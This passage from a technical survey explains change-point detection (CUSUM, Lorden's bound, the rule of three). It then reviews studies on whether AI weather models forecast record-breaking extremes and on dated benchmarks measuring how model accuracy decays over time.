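$$S_t=\max\!\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right)$$

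Without the reset to zero, a long normal period would push the score far below zero, and evidence of a change would first have to cancel out that deficit, as with the running average. With the reset, the score equals the strongest evidence for a change at any past date. Wang and Xie (2022) note in *Sequential change-point detection* that the detector needs to store only this one number.

Suppose f₀ has 1 failure in 10,000 decisions and f₁ has 1 in 1,000. A failure is ten times as likely under f₁, so it adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the score. A success is slightly less likely under f₁, so it subtracts about 0.0009, and about 2,560 successes cancel one failure. Under normal conditions, failures are 10,000 decisions apart on average, and the score usually falls back to zero between them. After the change, they are about 1,000 decisions apart, so the successes in between subtract about 0.9 and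 the score gains about 1.4 per thousand decisions.

### Lorden's bound

A lower threshold catches changes sooner but raises more false alarms. The usual measure of false alarms is the *average run length*, the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, found how short the detection delay can be for a given average run length γ. He measured the delay at its worst, over every possible time of change and every possible history before it. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, describe this as the first theory of its kind. His bound is

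$$\text{expected delay}\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\gamma}{D(f_1\,\|\,f_0)}\,\big(1+o(1)\big)$$

where o(1) is a correction that shrinks to zero as γ grows. The denominator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old:

$$D(f_1\,\|\,f_0)=\sum_x f_1(x)\,\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

The divergence is the average, over cases drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each case is under the new distribution than under the old. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. It is also the average amount that each case adds to the CUSUM score after a change, before any resets.

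The numerator in the delay ln γ/D comes from the limit on false alarms. Under the old conditions, a likelihood ratio that starts accumulating at any given case has at most a 1/γ chance of ever reaching γ. Lorden showed that if a detector starts such a test at every case and stops when the first one reaches γ, it runs for at least γ cases on average before a false alarm. CUSUM with threshold ln γ is this detector. After a change, its score rises by an average of D per case, so it takes about ln γ/D cases to reach the threshold.

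*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) proves that no other rule does better in the limit. If false alarms are rare on average, there must be some stretch of time in which a false alarm is very unlikely. If a change happens at the start of that stretch, an alarm becomes likely within it only if the new cases provide a great deal of evidence, and a stretch much shorter than ln γ/D rarely contains enough.

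### A tenfold rise in failures

Take the rise from 1 failure in 10,000 decisions to 1 in 1,000, and allow one false alarm per million decisions. The divergence is

$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{0.0001}+0.999\,\ln\frac{0.999}{0.9999}\approx 0.0014$$

The logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the formula gives a delay of about 9,850 decisions, containing about ten failures. For a rise from 1% to 10%, the divergence is about 0.144 and the delay is about 96 decisions, which also contain about ten failures. Each failure provides the same amount of evidence in both examples, but collecting ten failures takes about a hundred times as long in the first.

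If the system makes 1,000 decisions a day and each correct answer arrives after 30 days, the first delay is about 40 days, because it takes 10 days to accumulate the cases and 30 more to learn how the last of them turned out. In that time the system makes about 40,000 decisions under the new conditions, and about 40 of them fail, compared with 4 at the old failure rate. Accepting only a tenth as many false alarms would lengthen the delay by less than two days, and getting the answers in 15 days instead of 30 would shorten it by 15 days.

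These delays are approximations for very large γ, and they are inaccurate at a γ of one million when failures are rare. Bartroff and Tartakovsky note that George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, whatever the average run length. CUSUM's delay is therefore the true minimum, and calculating it directly gives lower figures than the approximations.

| Rise in failure rate | Divergence | Delay by the formula | Delay of CUSUM, calculated directly |
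|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.0014 | 9,850 decisions | about 4,000 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.144 | 96 decisions | about 70 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 | 0.000039 | 358,000 decisions | about 67,000 |

The difference comes from the threshold. Wang and Xie show that a threshold of ln γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ, but the actual run length can be much longer. Only a failure can push the score over the threshold, and at the old rate a million decisions contain about a hundred failures. With a threshold of 13.8, false alarms in the first example would occur about once in three billion decisions. A threshold of about 5.8 is enough to limit them to one in a million, and after the change the score reaches it in about 4,000 decisions, or about four failures. The total delay is then 34 days instead of 40, and nearly all of it is spent waiting for correct answers.

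Small changes are harder to detect, as the last row of the table shows. Even the best possible rule takes about 67 days of decisions to detect a doubling in the rate of a rare failure, and the label delay adds to that time.

### When nobody knows what the change will look like

Lorden's bound applies to a change whose form the designers know in advance. CUSUM can fail badly if the change differs from the one they planned for. Suppose they tune it for the tenfold rise, but the failure rate only doubles, to 2 in 10,000. The average step of the score is then 0.0002 × 2.3 − 0.0009, which is still negative. The score keeps drifting back to zero after the change, so only an unusual cluster of failures triggers an alarm. The average step becomes positive only when the rate passes about 3.9 in 10,000.

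Wang and Xie describe several remedies. One is to run many CUSUM detectors at once, each tuned to a different change. Another, the generalised likelihood ratio, tests every possible date and size of change at each step. Lorden proved that this method also attains his bound in the limit for a broad family of distributions, but the computation usually grows with the length of the record. Searching only a recent window keeps the computation manageable, but the window must cover at least ln γ/D cases, where D is the divergence of the smallest change the detector should catch. A third method, adaptive CUSUM, keeps estimating the new distribution as cases arrive.

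Normal conditions may also be uncertain. Ram and Ramdas extended the bound to cases where the old distribution could be any member of a family. The formula then uses the new distribution's divergence from the family member that most resembles it. If the operators know only that the normal failure rate is at most 2 in 10,000, the formula's delay for a rise to 1 in 1,000 grows from 9,850 decisions to about 17,000.

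Changes in images and text are also hard to detect because the probability of a whole image is hard to compute. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (Wu, Diao and colleagues, 2023) replaces the likelihood ratio with a score that needs only the slope of the log-probability, which is easier to obtain. The paper also cites an experiment in which the likelihoods learned by a generative model could not distinguish one set of images from another, so a detector that relies on such likelihoods can miss a change even when the two distributions differ greatly.

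The basic theory also assumes that cases are independent and that the change is sudden. Tze Leung Lai showed in 1998 that the bound can hold for dependent cases if the average evidence per case settles to a steady value. But defaults in a town with one employer are not separate evidence of a nationwide change. A gradual change has a low divergence at first, so its early cases provide little evidence.

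### Prior knowledge and richer signals

Some of the evidence about a change can come from outside the stream of cases, as when a designer can put probabilities on the date of the change. Albert Shiryaev worked out the best rule for this situation in the 1960s. Karunamuni and Zhang explain in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution* that the rule raises an alarm once the probability that the change has already happened, given the data so far, passes a fixed level.

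Suppose a hospital replaces its scanners on a known date, and its engineers think there is an even chance that this raised a model's failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. To become 99% sure that it did, they need a likelihood ratio of 99, whose natural logarithm is 4.6. If the rate did rise, they can expect that much evidence after about 3,300 decisions. If they had thought the chance of a rise was only 1 in 1,000, they would need about 8,200. Prior beliefs speed up detection only if they are reasonable, and an engineer who is wrongly confident that new scanners make no difference will take longer to notice the rise.

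Knowing the form of the change in advance also helps. If the engineers know that new scanners invert the colours, they can test for that directly instead of searching through every possible change.

The other approach is to increase the divergence by measuring something more informative. *FAST* (2026) derives a version of Lorden's bound for a monitor that can read only some of its sensors at a time, and the delay depends on how much information the best choice of sensors provides. When failures are rare, near misses may be more informative. If near misses rise from 1% to 10% of decisions while failures rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the formula gives a delay of 9,850 decisions when monitoring failures and 96 when monitoring near misses. A lender that records missed payments also gets its evidence earlier, because borrowers miss a payment before they fall 90 days behind. This works only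 if the relation between the early signal and the outcome stays the same, and that relation can also drift.

Pooling records increases the supply of cases. Ten similar lenders facing the same change would together need about as many loans to detect it as one lender would alone, but they would gather that many in a tenth of the time.

A detector can be slow even with informative signals if it combines them poorly. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied Lorden's bound to detecting when a language model starts making things up. Language models write text in small units called tokens, and Itkin estimated that 33 measurements on each token provide a divergence of about 3.5. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the bound on the delay is ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens when they caught the change, and 56 to 66 when missed changes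 are included. Itkin proved that a detector using any score other than the likelihood ratio is slower in proportion to the information it loses, and found that the learned score kept less than a quarter of the divergence. The estimate of 3.5 relies on a simplified model of the measurements, so the true minimum delay could be different.

### Events with no record

A detector of rising failure rates needs failures to count, but even a record with none puts a limit on how common they are likely to be. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if there are no failures in n trials, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

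Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 trials without a failure. The upper limit is much looser for small groups. If none of the lender's ten loans to recently unemployed people had defaulted, the rule would put the upper limit on their default rate at 30% (the exact calculation gives 26%). The limit also applies only while conditions stay as they were when the data were collected.

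The detection formula does not cover unprecedented events that had probability zero under the old distribution. Such an event makes the likelihood ratio and the divergence infinite, so the formula gives a delay of zero. This is right in a narrow sense, because a single occurrence proves that the old distribution no longer holds. Ram and Ramdas exclude this case by requiring a finite divergence. In practice, a fitted model may give the event a small positive probability, or its inputs may not show that anything unusual has happened.

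A detector can react to a new kind of event only after it occurs, so even an immediate alarm comes too late for the first case. The model's accuracy on that case depends entirely on how well what it learned from other cases carries over. One occurrence also gives developers little data for refitting the model.

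## Weather experiments on events stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting is a good field for testing how well neural networks generalize to unprecedented events, because they now compete with physics-based models.

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere and uses the equations of motion to calculate how it will change. It approximates processes too small for the model's grid, such as individual clouds, and these approximations can be less accurate in extreme conditions. A learned forecast starts from a similar estimate, but a neural network calculates the next state, usually six hours ahead, and then uses its output as input for the next step. Most of these networks learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining observations with a physics-based model.

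Neural networks now forecast the weather more accurately, on average, than physics-based models. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. They cite GraphCast, a network that beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast, HRES, on 90% of 1,380 measures. They found less agreement about extremes, and only a handful of the studies dealt with record-breaking events.

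Several features of weather allow a clean test. The correct answer arrives within days, so label delay is short. Developers usually publish the years their training data cover. Physics-based models provide a rival forecast that is not limited by the range of past weather. The laws of motion stay the same, so an unprecedented storm is mainly a covariate shift. A bad forecast of it therefore shows that the network failed to extend a relation that still holds. Messori and colleagues describe an early warning from 2019, in which a network reproduced a simple chaotic system almost perfectly but did very poorly on any part of the system that researchers had left out of its training.

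### Training without the strongest cyclones

The most direct way to test a weather model on an event stronger than any it has seen is to remove all events that strong from its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), using FourCastNet, an early weather network that takes little compute to train by current standards. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, pressures below about 988 hectopascals (hPa) correspond roughly to Categories 3 to 5, and those below 970 hPa to Category 5, the strongest class.

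The researchers made five versions of the 1979–2015 training data and trained five networks on each version. Each sample in the data is a snapshot of the whole globe.

| Training data | Samples removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly accurate, though somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | A quarter, none of them with a strong cyclone | About as good as with the full data |
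| No strong cyclones | All with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also a quarter | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| No strong cyclones in the Western Pacific | Those with such pressures there | Many Pacific storms fall well below 970 hPa |
| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Those with such pressures there | Many Atlantic storms fall well below 970 hPa |

The test covered 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting conditions for each. When a forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong cyclones had some skill for the first day, but then the predicted strengthening slowed sharply. When the forecast began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, they predicted that it would weaken towards the pressures in their training data. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day,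 all forecasts from these networks stayed above 980 hPa for five days. Almost all forecasts from the networks trained on full or randomly reduced data fell below 970 hPa, although about a day late.

The networks trained without strong cyclones scored as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and storm paths. A forecasting centre that checked only these scores would have had no reason to reject those networks before the first Category 5 storm.

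Removing the same amount of data at random did no harm, so the missing storms must have caused the failure. This control makes the experiment the strongest evidence on extrapolation in any of the weather studies, but it covers only one network and one kind of event. Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to newer networks because those networks learn in a similar way, but they did not test any.

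They also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical rule. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds circling a cyclone should balance the pull of the low pressure at its centre. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, neither the networks trained on the full data nor those trained without strong cyclones reproduced this balance. The networks trained on the full data still forecast strong storms fairly well, so adding the rule to a network might not help it forecast storms stronger than any in its training data.

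The results in the last two rows of the table are more encouraging. Training on strong cyclones in one ocean helped the networks forecast them in another, even though the inputs implicitly reveal the location. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms did about as well as those trained on the full data on three of 13 storms there, and worse on the other ten. Sun and colleagues suggest that these networks had too few strong storms to learn from. That is plausible for the Western Pacific, which accounted for about 51% of the cyclones removed in the global version, but less so for the North Atlantic, which accounted for only about 9%. Local examples may therefore help beyond adding to the number of strong storms.

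The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many winter storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help the network forecast strong tropical cyclones. Such winter storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour, and pressure and wind are related differently in the two. A storm is therefore unprecedented for a network when its training data contain no storms that work in a similar way.

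### Dubai's rain and storms elsewhere

In *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report that Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about a year and a half's worth, and that another site in the country recorded 259.5 mm. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied how three neural networks forecast this storm. They used ERA5's lower figures, which average the rain over a square 100 km wide. By that measure, 60 mm fell in 12 hours, while the maximum for the same area in the training data was 33 mm.

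GraphCast and ECMWF's own network, AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast forecast more than 40 mm eight days ahead. A third network, FuXi, got the timing right but forecast less than 33 mm five days ahead. The case shows that a network can forecast far more rain than its training data contain for that place. It does not show an advantage for AI, because ECMWF's physics-based model also predicted the storm accurately.

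Sun and colleagues considered whether the network had worked out the heavy rain from weaker storms near Dubai (*extrapolation*) or applied what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere (*translocation*). The training data included many similar storms between 20 and 50 degrees north with at least as much rain, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. To find out which explanation was right, the researchers trained GraphCast further on altered data in which no similar storm outside the Dubai area produced more than 30 mm, leaving the Dubai records unchanged. The rain forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, while the forecast of winds and pressure stayed good and global accuracy hardly changed.

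This shows that rainfall in other places affects the forecast for Dubai. It is weaker evidence that the network cannot extrapolate, because the altered data paired the conditions for very heavy rain with 30 mm of rain, which taught the network a false upper limit. The cyclone experiment does not have this problem, because the researchers removed the strong storms altogether.

Training on similar events elsewhere does not guarantee a good forecast either. Sun and colleagues looked at the five wettest storms of the same type from 2020 to 2023, each with more than 90 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's training data contained stronger ones, but its five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 mm. This may partly be because networks tend to smooth out small features. A forecast that puts heavy rain slightly in the wrong place is penalized twice, once where it predicted the rain and once where the rain fell,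 so a vague, moderate forecast can score better. FuXi's forecasts for Dubai fit this explanation, rising from about 25 mm five days ahead to 44 mm one day ahead, although the event was equally rare at both lead times.

In other case studies, Messori and colleagues also found that learned forecasts did better on an event's place than on its strength. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the American High Plains and lowered temperatures by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, learned forecasts put the front in the right place at the right time more often than physics-based forecasts, which moved it too slowly. But the learned forecasts made the fall in temperature too gentle. Researchers who studied the front speculated that the networks had learned the usual, faster speed of such fronts. If so, they got the timing right because the front's speed was ordinary.

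*A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong, China* (2025) describes an exception. Global AI models forecast about the right order of magnitude of daily rain for rainstorms in August 2025, while ECMWF's physics-based model forecast less than 100 mm near Hong Kong, mostly 50 to 70 mm. Researchers tend to choose such cases because something remarkable happened, so a collection of them cannot show how often either kind of model fails.

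### A test on 249,000 records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every record-breaking reading from 2020 rather than choosing cases by hand. They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells and set the records for each calendar month using the cell's highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. The 2020 readings broke 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

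These records come from far fewer separate events, because a single heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells for several days. Many of the records are also unprecedented only for their location and month. A temperature that breaks the March record in Siberia may be normal there in July, and normal in India all year.

Across all readings in 2020, the three networks tested (GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather) forecast wind more accurately than HRES at most lead times. GraphCast and FuXi also forecast temperature more accurately at most lead times, but Pangu-Weather did not beat HRES on temperature. On record-breaking readings alone, HRES had smaller errors than every network for heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. These results are compatible because heat records made up only about one in 1,100 readings, too few to affect the average much.

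The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a reading broke the record. They forecast temperatures that were too low in record heat and too high in record cold, as if there were a soft limit near the local record. HRES's errors grew much less, and for cold records they hardly grew at all. The networks also forecast too few records and tended to go wrong on the same events, perhaps because they had learned from the same data.

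The soft limit is hard to reconcile with the Dubai forecasts. If networks could freely use what they had learned from other regions, they should have forecast a Siberian heat record well, since far higher temperatures are common elsewhere. A precedent may help only if it matches the whole weather pattern, including the terrain and the season, and few places may provide such a match.

Zhang and colleagues found that their result held in 2018, in most climate zones and with a different definition of a record. They also addressed the *forecaster's dilemma*, which arises when researchers score forecasts only on days when a record occurred. A forecaster who always exaggerates then looks good, because the scores leave out false alarms. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES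 still did better. The main comparison gave the networks an advantage, because their starting conditions used observations from up to nine hours after the official start of the forecast, compared with three hours for HRES.

### Average forecasts and single runs

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison was unfair for a different reason. The networks that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single forecast and were trained to minimize squared error. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the probability-weighted average of all possible outcomes. HRES is one simulation of how the weather could develop, so it can reach extremes that an average smooths away.

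Suppose the evidence on Monday implies a 90% chance of 36 °C on Thursday and a 10% chance of 41 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. A network that minimises squared error will forecast the average, 36.5 °C, so it will never predict a record in this situation, even if its probabilities are exactly right. An ideal single run would give 41 °C one time in ten, so it would predict records as often as they occur.

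This explains why the networks forecast too few records, but not why their errors were larger when records occurred. The single run cannot predict which Thursdays will be the hot ones. On the Thursdays that reach 41 °C, it still gives 36 °C nine times out of ten, so it is too low by 4.5 °C on average, the same as the average forecast. Its root-mean-square error, the measure Zhang and colleagues used, is about 4.7 °C, slightly worse than the average forecast's 4.5 °C. The same holds in general when an average and a single run are based on the same information and the correct odds.

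HRES must therefore have had some other advantage on the records. Wessel and colleagues' own figures support this. When heat records occurred in 2022, HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of cases, whereas just another run with the same information would have been warmer about half the time. HRES used a finer grid than the ensemble did that year, which may have helped in mountains and along coasts. Averaging should also matter least at short lead times, when few outcomes are still possible, but Zhang and colleagues found the widest gap between HRES and the networks at those lead times.

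Wessel and colleagues also cite recent studies in which single forecasts from AI models, after a suitable statistical correction, contained more information about extremes than physics-based forecasts did. A forecast that is too mild on record days can still be useful if users know how to adjust it.

### Comparing ensembles

Comparing *ensemble forecasts* avoids the problem. An ensemble is a set of forecasts from one system, and their spread represents the system's uncertainty, so the physics-based and AI systems both give a range of outcomes with probabilities. Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two from Google, WeatherGen (an operational version of the GenCast network) and the newer WeatherNext 2. They looked at heat over land in 2022 and again defined records against 1979–2017.

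The experiments also included a corrected version of the physics-based ensemble, because weather services rarely issue raw forecasts. The correction used errors from 2018 and 2019 to adjust the ensemble's average and spread at each place.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Improvement in Brier score for records | Records that occurred per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | 39–45% | (baseline) | 1.48 |
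| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | about 0.97 |

The first column of figures covers lead times from 12 hours to five days, and the other two cover forecasts made three days ahead. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). It penalises both false alarms and misses.

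The raw physics-based ensemble missed far more records than the AI ensembles, but a simple correction brought its misses down to the same level. Most of the gap therefore came from the raw ensemble being too cool and too narrow, so it is little evidence about whether physics-based or learned models handle new extremes better. However, the corrected ensemble forecast about 40% more records than occurred. The AI ensembles forecast close to the right number and had better Brier scores than either physics-based version, so they were the better choice for a forecaster preparing for heat in 2022.

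During the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London on 19 July was higher than every member of the raw physics-based ensemble had predicted 36 hours and even 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles still gave a substantial probability of temperatures close to the actual temperature. In Brussels, the AI ensembles at first forecast too much heat, but corrected this as the day approached.

The size of the AI advantage depends on what counts as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues took it mainly from HRES's starting conditions, which come from a newer and more detailed system than ERA5. There were 795,818 heat records in 2022 based on those conditions and 622,799 based on ERA5, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Some of the apparent records must therefore reflect differences between the two reconstructions, particularly in mountains. When the researchers used ERA5 as the truth, the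 results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight Greenwich time.

Thermometer readings are a more independent check, although both reconstructions also use them. At 5,778 weather stations, 62 to 63% of records were hotter than every member of the raw physics-based ensemble, compared with 50 to 52% for the AI ensembles, so the AI ensembles still did better.

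### Which records were new to the networks

Several of the tested networks were trained on data from after 2017, so a temperature that broke the 1979–2017 record may not have been unprecedented for them.

| Network | Tested by | Test year | Training data end in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather and FuXi | Zhang and colleagues | 2020 | 2017 |
| GraphCast | Zhang and colleagues | 2020 | 2019 |
| GraphCast, operational version | Zhang and colleagues | 2020 | 2021 |
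| GenCast, original version | Wessel and colleagues | 2020 | 2018 |
| WeatherGen | Wessel and colleagues | 2022 | 2021 |
| WeatherNext 2 | Wessel and colleagues | 2022 | 2021 or 2022, depending on the version |

Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra training years strengthen their conclusion. The operational GraphCast had trained on weather from the test year itself, yet HRES still forecast the record-breaking events better.

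The training dates weaken the link between Wessel and colleagues' results and unprecedented events. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) explain in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* that the WeatherGen forecasts for each year come from a network trained on data up to the start of that year. The network that forecast 2022 had therefore also trained on 2018 to 2021. In an unchanging climate, those four years would contain a higher temperature for about 9% of the heat records that 2022 set against 1979–2017, and warming probably makes that share larger. Most of the records may still have exceeded anything in the training data, but the network had also learned about a warmer climate from the later years.

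WeatherNext 2 raises a more serious concern, because Alet and colleagues used 2022 to compare designs during development and then trained the final version on data that included that year. If Wessel and colleagues tested forecasts from the final version, the model had already been trained on the weather it was forecasting. If the forecasts came from an earlier version, Alet and colleagues had still chosen its design partly from results for 2022. The general result does not depend on WeatherNext 2, because WeatherGen had a similar lead over the physics-based ensemble.

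The original GenCast provides a cleaner test, because its training data end in 2018 (*GenCast*, 2023) and Wessel and colleagues tested it on 2020. It clearly beat the physics-based ensemble on heat records when they scored the forecasts against ERA5. That margin is probably too large, because GenCast learned from ERA5, which favours it in this comparison. When they used HRES's starting conditions as the reference instead, GenCast did worst of all the systems.

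These results concern heat, which varies smoothly from place to place and provides many examples. The AI ensembles were no worse than the physics-based one at forecasting record heat in 2022, but Wessel and colleagues say their study does not rule out trouble with extrapolation. An ensemble can do this well by giving some probability to temperatures slightly above the old record, which is much easier than predicting a Category 5 cyclone after learning only from weak ones.

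### Better cyclone tracks and weak peak winds

Cyclones are a harder test for ensembles. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on storms from 2025, after the networks' training data ended. They tested FGN, the research name for WeatherNext 2, and the operational GenCast. For each storm, they turned the ensemble members' predicted positions into a probability map and checked how much probability it gave to the storm's true position.

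FGN did better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast on 78%. The researchers left out 12 other storms because too few ensemble members contained a recognisable cyclone. Both AI ensembles also placed the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately.

Both AI ensembles still forecast peak winds that were too weak. The physics-based ensemble's average peak wind stayed within 10% of the reference value, while the AI ensembles fell further below it at short and medium lead times. The training data is one likely cause, because ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds. Developers had trained both networks further on more detailed operational data, but this did not remove the error. A network that copied ERA5 perfectly would still underestimate cyclone winds, so the error is not clear evidence of a failure to extrapolate.

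The good track forecasts are not clear evidence that AI models can handle storms stronger than any in their training data either. Winds across a wide region steer a cyclone, and those winds are usually ordinary even when the storm is exceptional. In the removal experiment, FourCastNet predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about equally well with and without strong cyclones in its training data. Chalumeau and colleagues also included any storm of at least hurricane strength, and the training data contain many storms that strong. Their study shows that AI ensembles are good at forecasting the location of rare events, which is often what people need to know first, but it provides less evidence about how well they forecast the strength of an unprecedented one.

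But they found that the operational AI ensembles reproduced how wind and pressure vary together in the reference data, after they adjusted for errors in the typical values of each. FourCastNet had failed a stricter check of the balance between wind and pressure, so newer networks may represent storm structure better, though the two tests are too different to compare directly.

### Combining the two kinds of model

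Messori and colleagues, who searched only peer-reviewed work, concluded that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking events better than AI models. But they noted that nearly all the evidence came from networks that give a single forecast, and that there were few independent tests of AI ensembles on such events. Wessel and colleagues' study begins to provide these tests for heat, but the question remains open for cyclone strength and extreme rain.

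Forecasters can combine the two kinds of model. In several studies that Messori and colleagues reviewed, a network supplied the large-scale weather pattern and a physics-based model worked out the local detail. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, this extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5 days. Forecasters then rely on the network only for the large-scale pattern, which is more likely than the local detail to resemble past weather. The combination can still fail in unusual conditions, for example if the large-scale pattern is itself new.

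Repeating the removal experiment with an AI ensemble would show how much its forecasts of extremes depend on similar events in its training data. Wessel and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind. The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Each of Sun and colleagues' 25 networks took four processors about a week to train, or about 28 processor-days. Each of WeatherNext 2's four networks took 490 processor-days, though on different chips from those Sun and colleagues used. Training two versions of WeatherNext 2, one with strong cyclones in the data and one without, would take almost 4,000 processor-days.

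## Dated benchmarks of how accuracy falls as a model ages

To measure how a model ages in ordinary use, researchers train it on archived records up to one date and test it on records from each later period. The archive already holds the correct answers, so researchers don't have to wait for labels and can measure in days a decline that would take years to observe in use.

### Reading a drift matrix

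Repeating the test for many training dates gives a table called a *drift matrix*. Suppose a lender trains three models on loans issued through the end of 2021, 2022 and 2023 respectively, and tests each one on loans left out of its training data. The accuracies in this example are invented.

| Trained through | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
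| 2022 | 89% | 88% | 83% |
| 2023 | 89% | 87% | 86% |

Each row shows one model's accuracy. The diagonal (90%, 88%, 86%) covers the last year of each model's training period, and the cells to its right cover later years. Holzinger and Colletti summarise such a matrix in three numbers. The in-distribution score is the average of the diagonal, here 88%. The future score is the average of the cells to its right, 83%. The *decay* is the in-distribution score minus the future score, 5 percentage points.

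Accuracy can fall along a row partly because the later test data is harder. The 2021 model loses ten points by 2023, but even a model trained through 2023 gets only 86% on that year's loans. Four of the ten points are therefore due to harder loans, and retraining could recover only the other six. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, correct for this by dividing the old model's accuracy by that of a model trained on the test year. Here the ratio is 80/86, or 93%. Their "stability horizon" is the number of years the ratio stays above a chosen tolerance. For a network that classified land use in satellite images, the horizon averaged 5.1 years. But the tolerance was 60%, so a model could lose two-fifths of the achievable accuracy and still count as stable, and the test extended only six years ahead.

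Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, made a similar correction for text. They trained small language models, each on web pages from a single year, and calculated the excess loss

$$\Delta L(s,t)=L(s,t)-L(t,t)$$

where L(s,t) is the error on text from year t of a model trained on year s. The excess grew smoothly with the gap between the two years. It was larger for models tested on later text than for models tested on earlier text, so a benchmark that ignores the order of the years will make ageing look milder than it is. Some of the change came from how the pages were gathered. The content shifted most sharply in 2017, when the project that collects the pages widened its coverage.

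### Accurate models lost the most points

Holzinger and Colletti built drift matrices for three collections. The first contains 37,921 portraits from American high-school yearbooks from 1905 to 2013, and the task is to predict the student's sex. The second is a sample of 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and the task is to predict the star rating from the text. The third contains titles and abstracts from the research repository arXiv from 2000 to 2025, and the task is to sort them into seven subjects. Each model was trained on all the data up to its cutoff.

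| Collection and measure | Type of model | Current data | Later data | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbooks, accuracy | Convolutional, medium and large | 92–93% | 78–79% | 13.7–13.9 points |
| | Fully connected, small | 69% | 62% | 7.1 points |
| | Pretrained | 66–80% | 58–71% | 7.9–10.4 points |
| Reviews, squared error (lower is better) | Recurrent | 0.68–0.71 | 0.80–0.82 | 0.106–0.128 |
| | Word-averaging | 0.76–0.77 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.075–0.089 |
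| | Pretrained | 0.81–1.02 | 0.85–1.09 | 0.043–0.099 |
| Abstracts, AUC | All types trained for the task | 0.97–0.98 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.027–0.034 |
| | Pretrained | 0.92–0.98 | 0.84–0.95 | 0.025–0.073 |

A convolutional network builds its features from small patches of an image, while a fully connected network takes the image as a flat list of pixels. A recurrent network processes words in order, but the word-averaging model discards their order. For the pretrained models, the researchers fitted only a simple final layer on top of an unchanged network trained earlier on other data.

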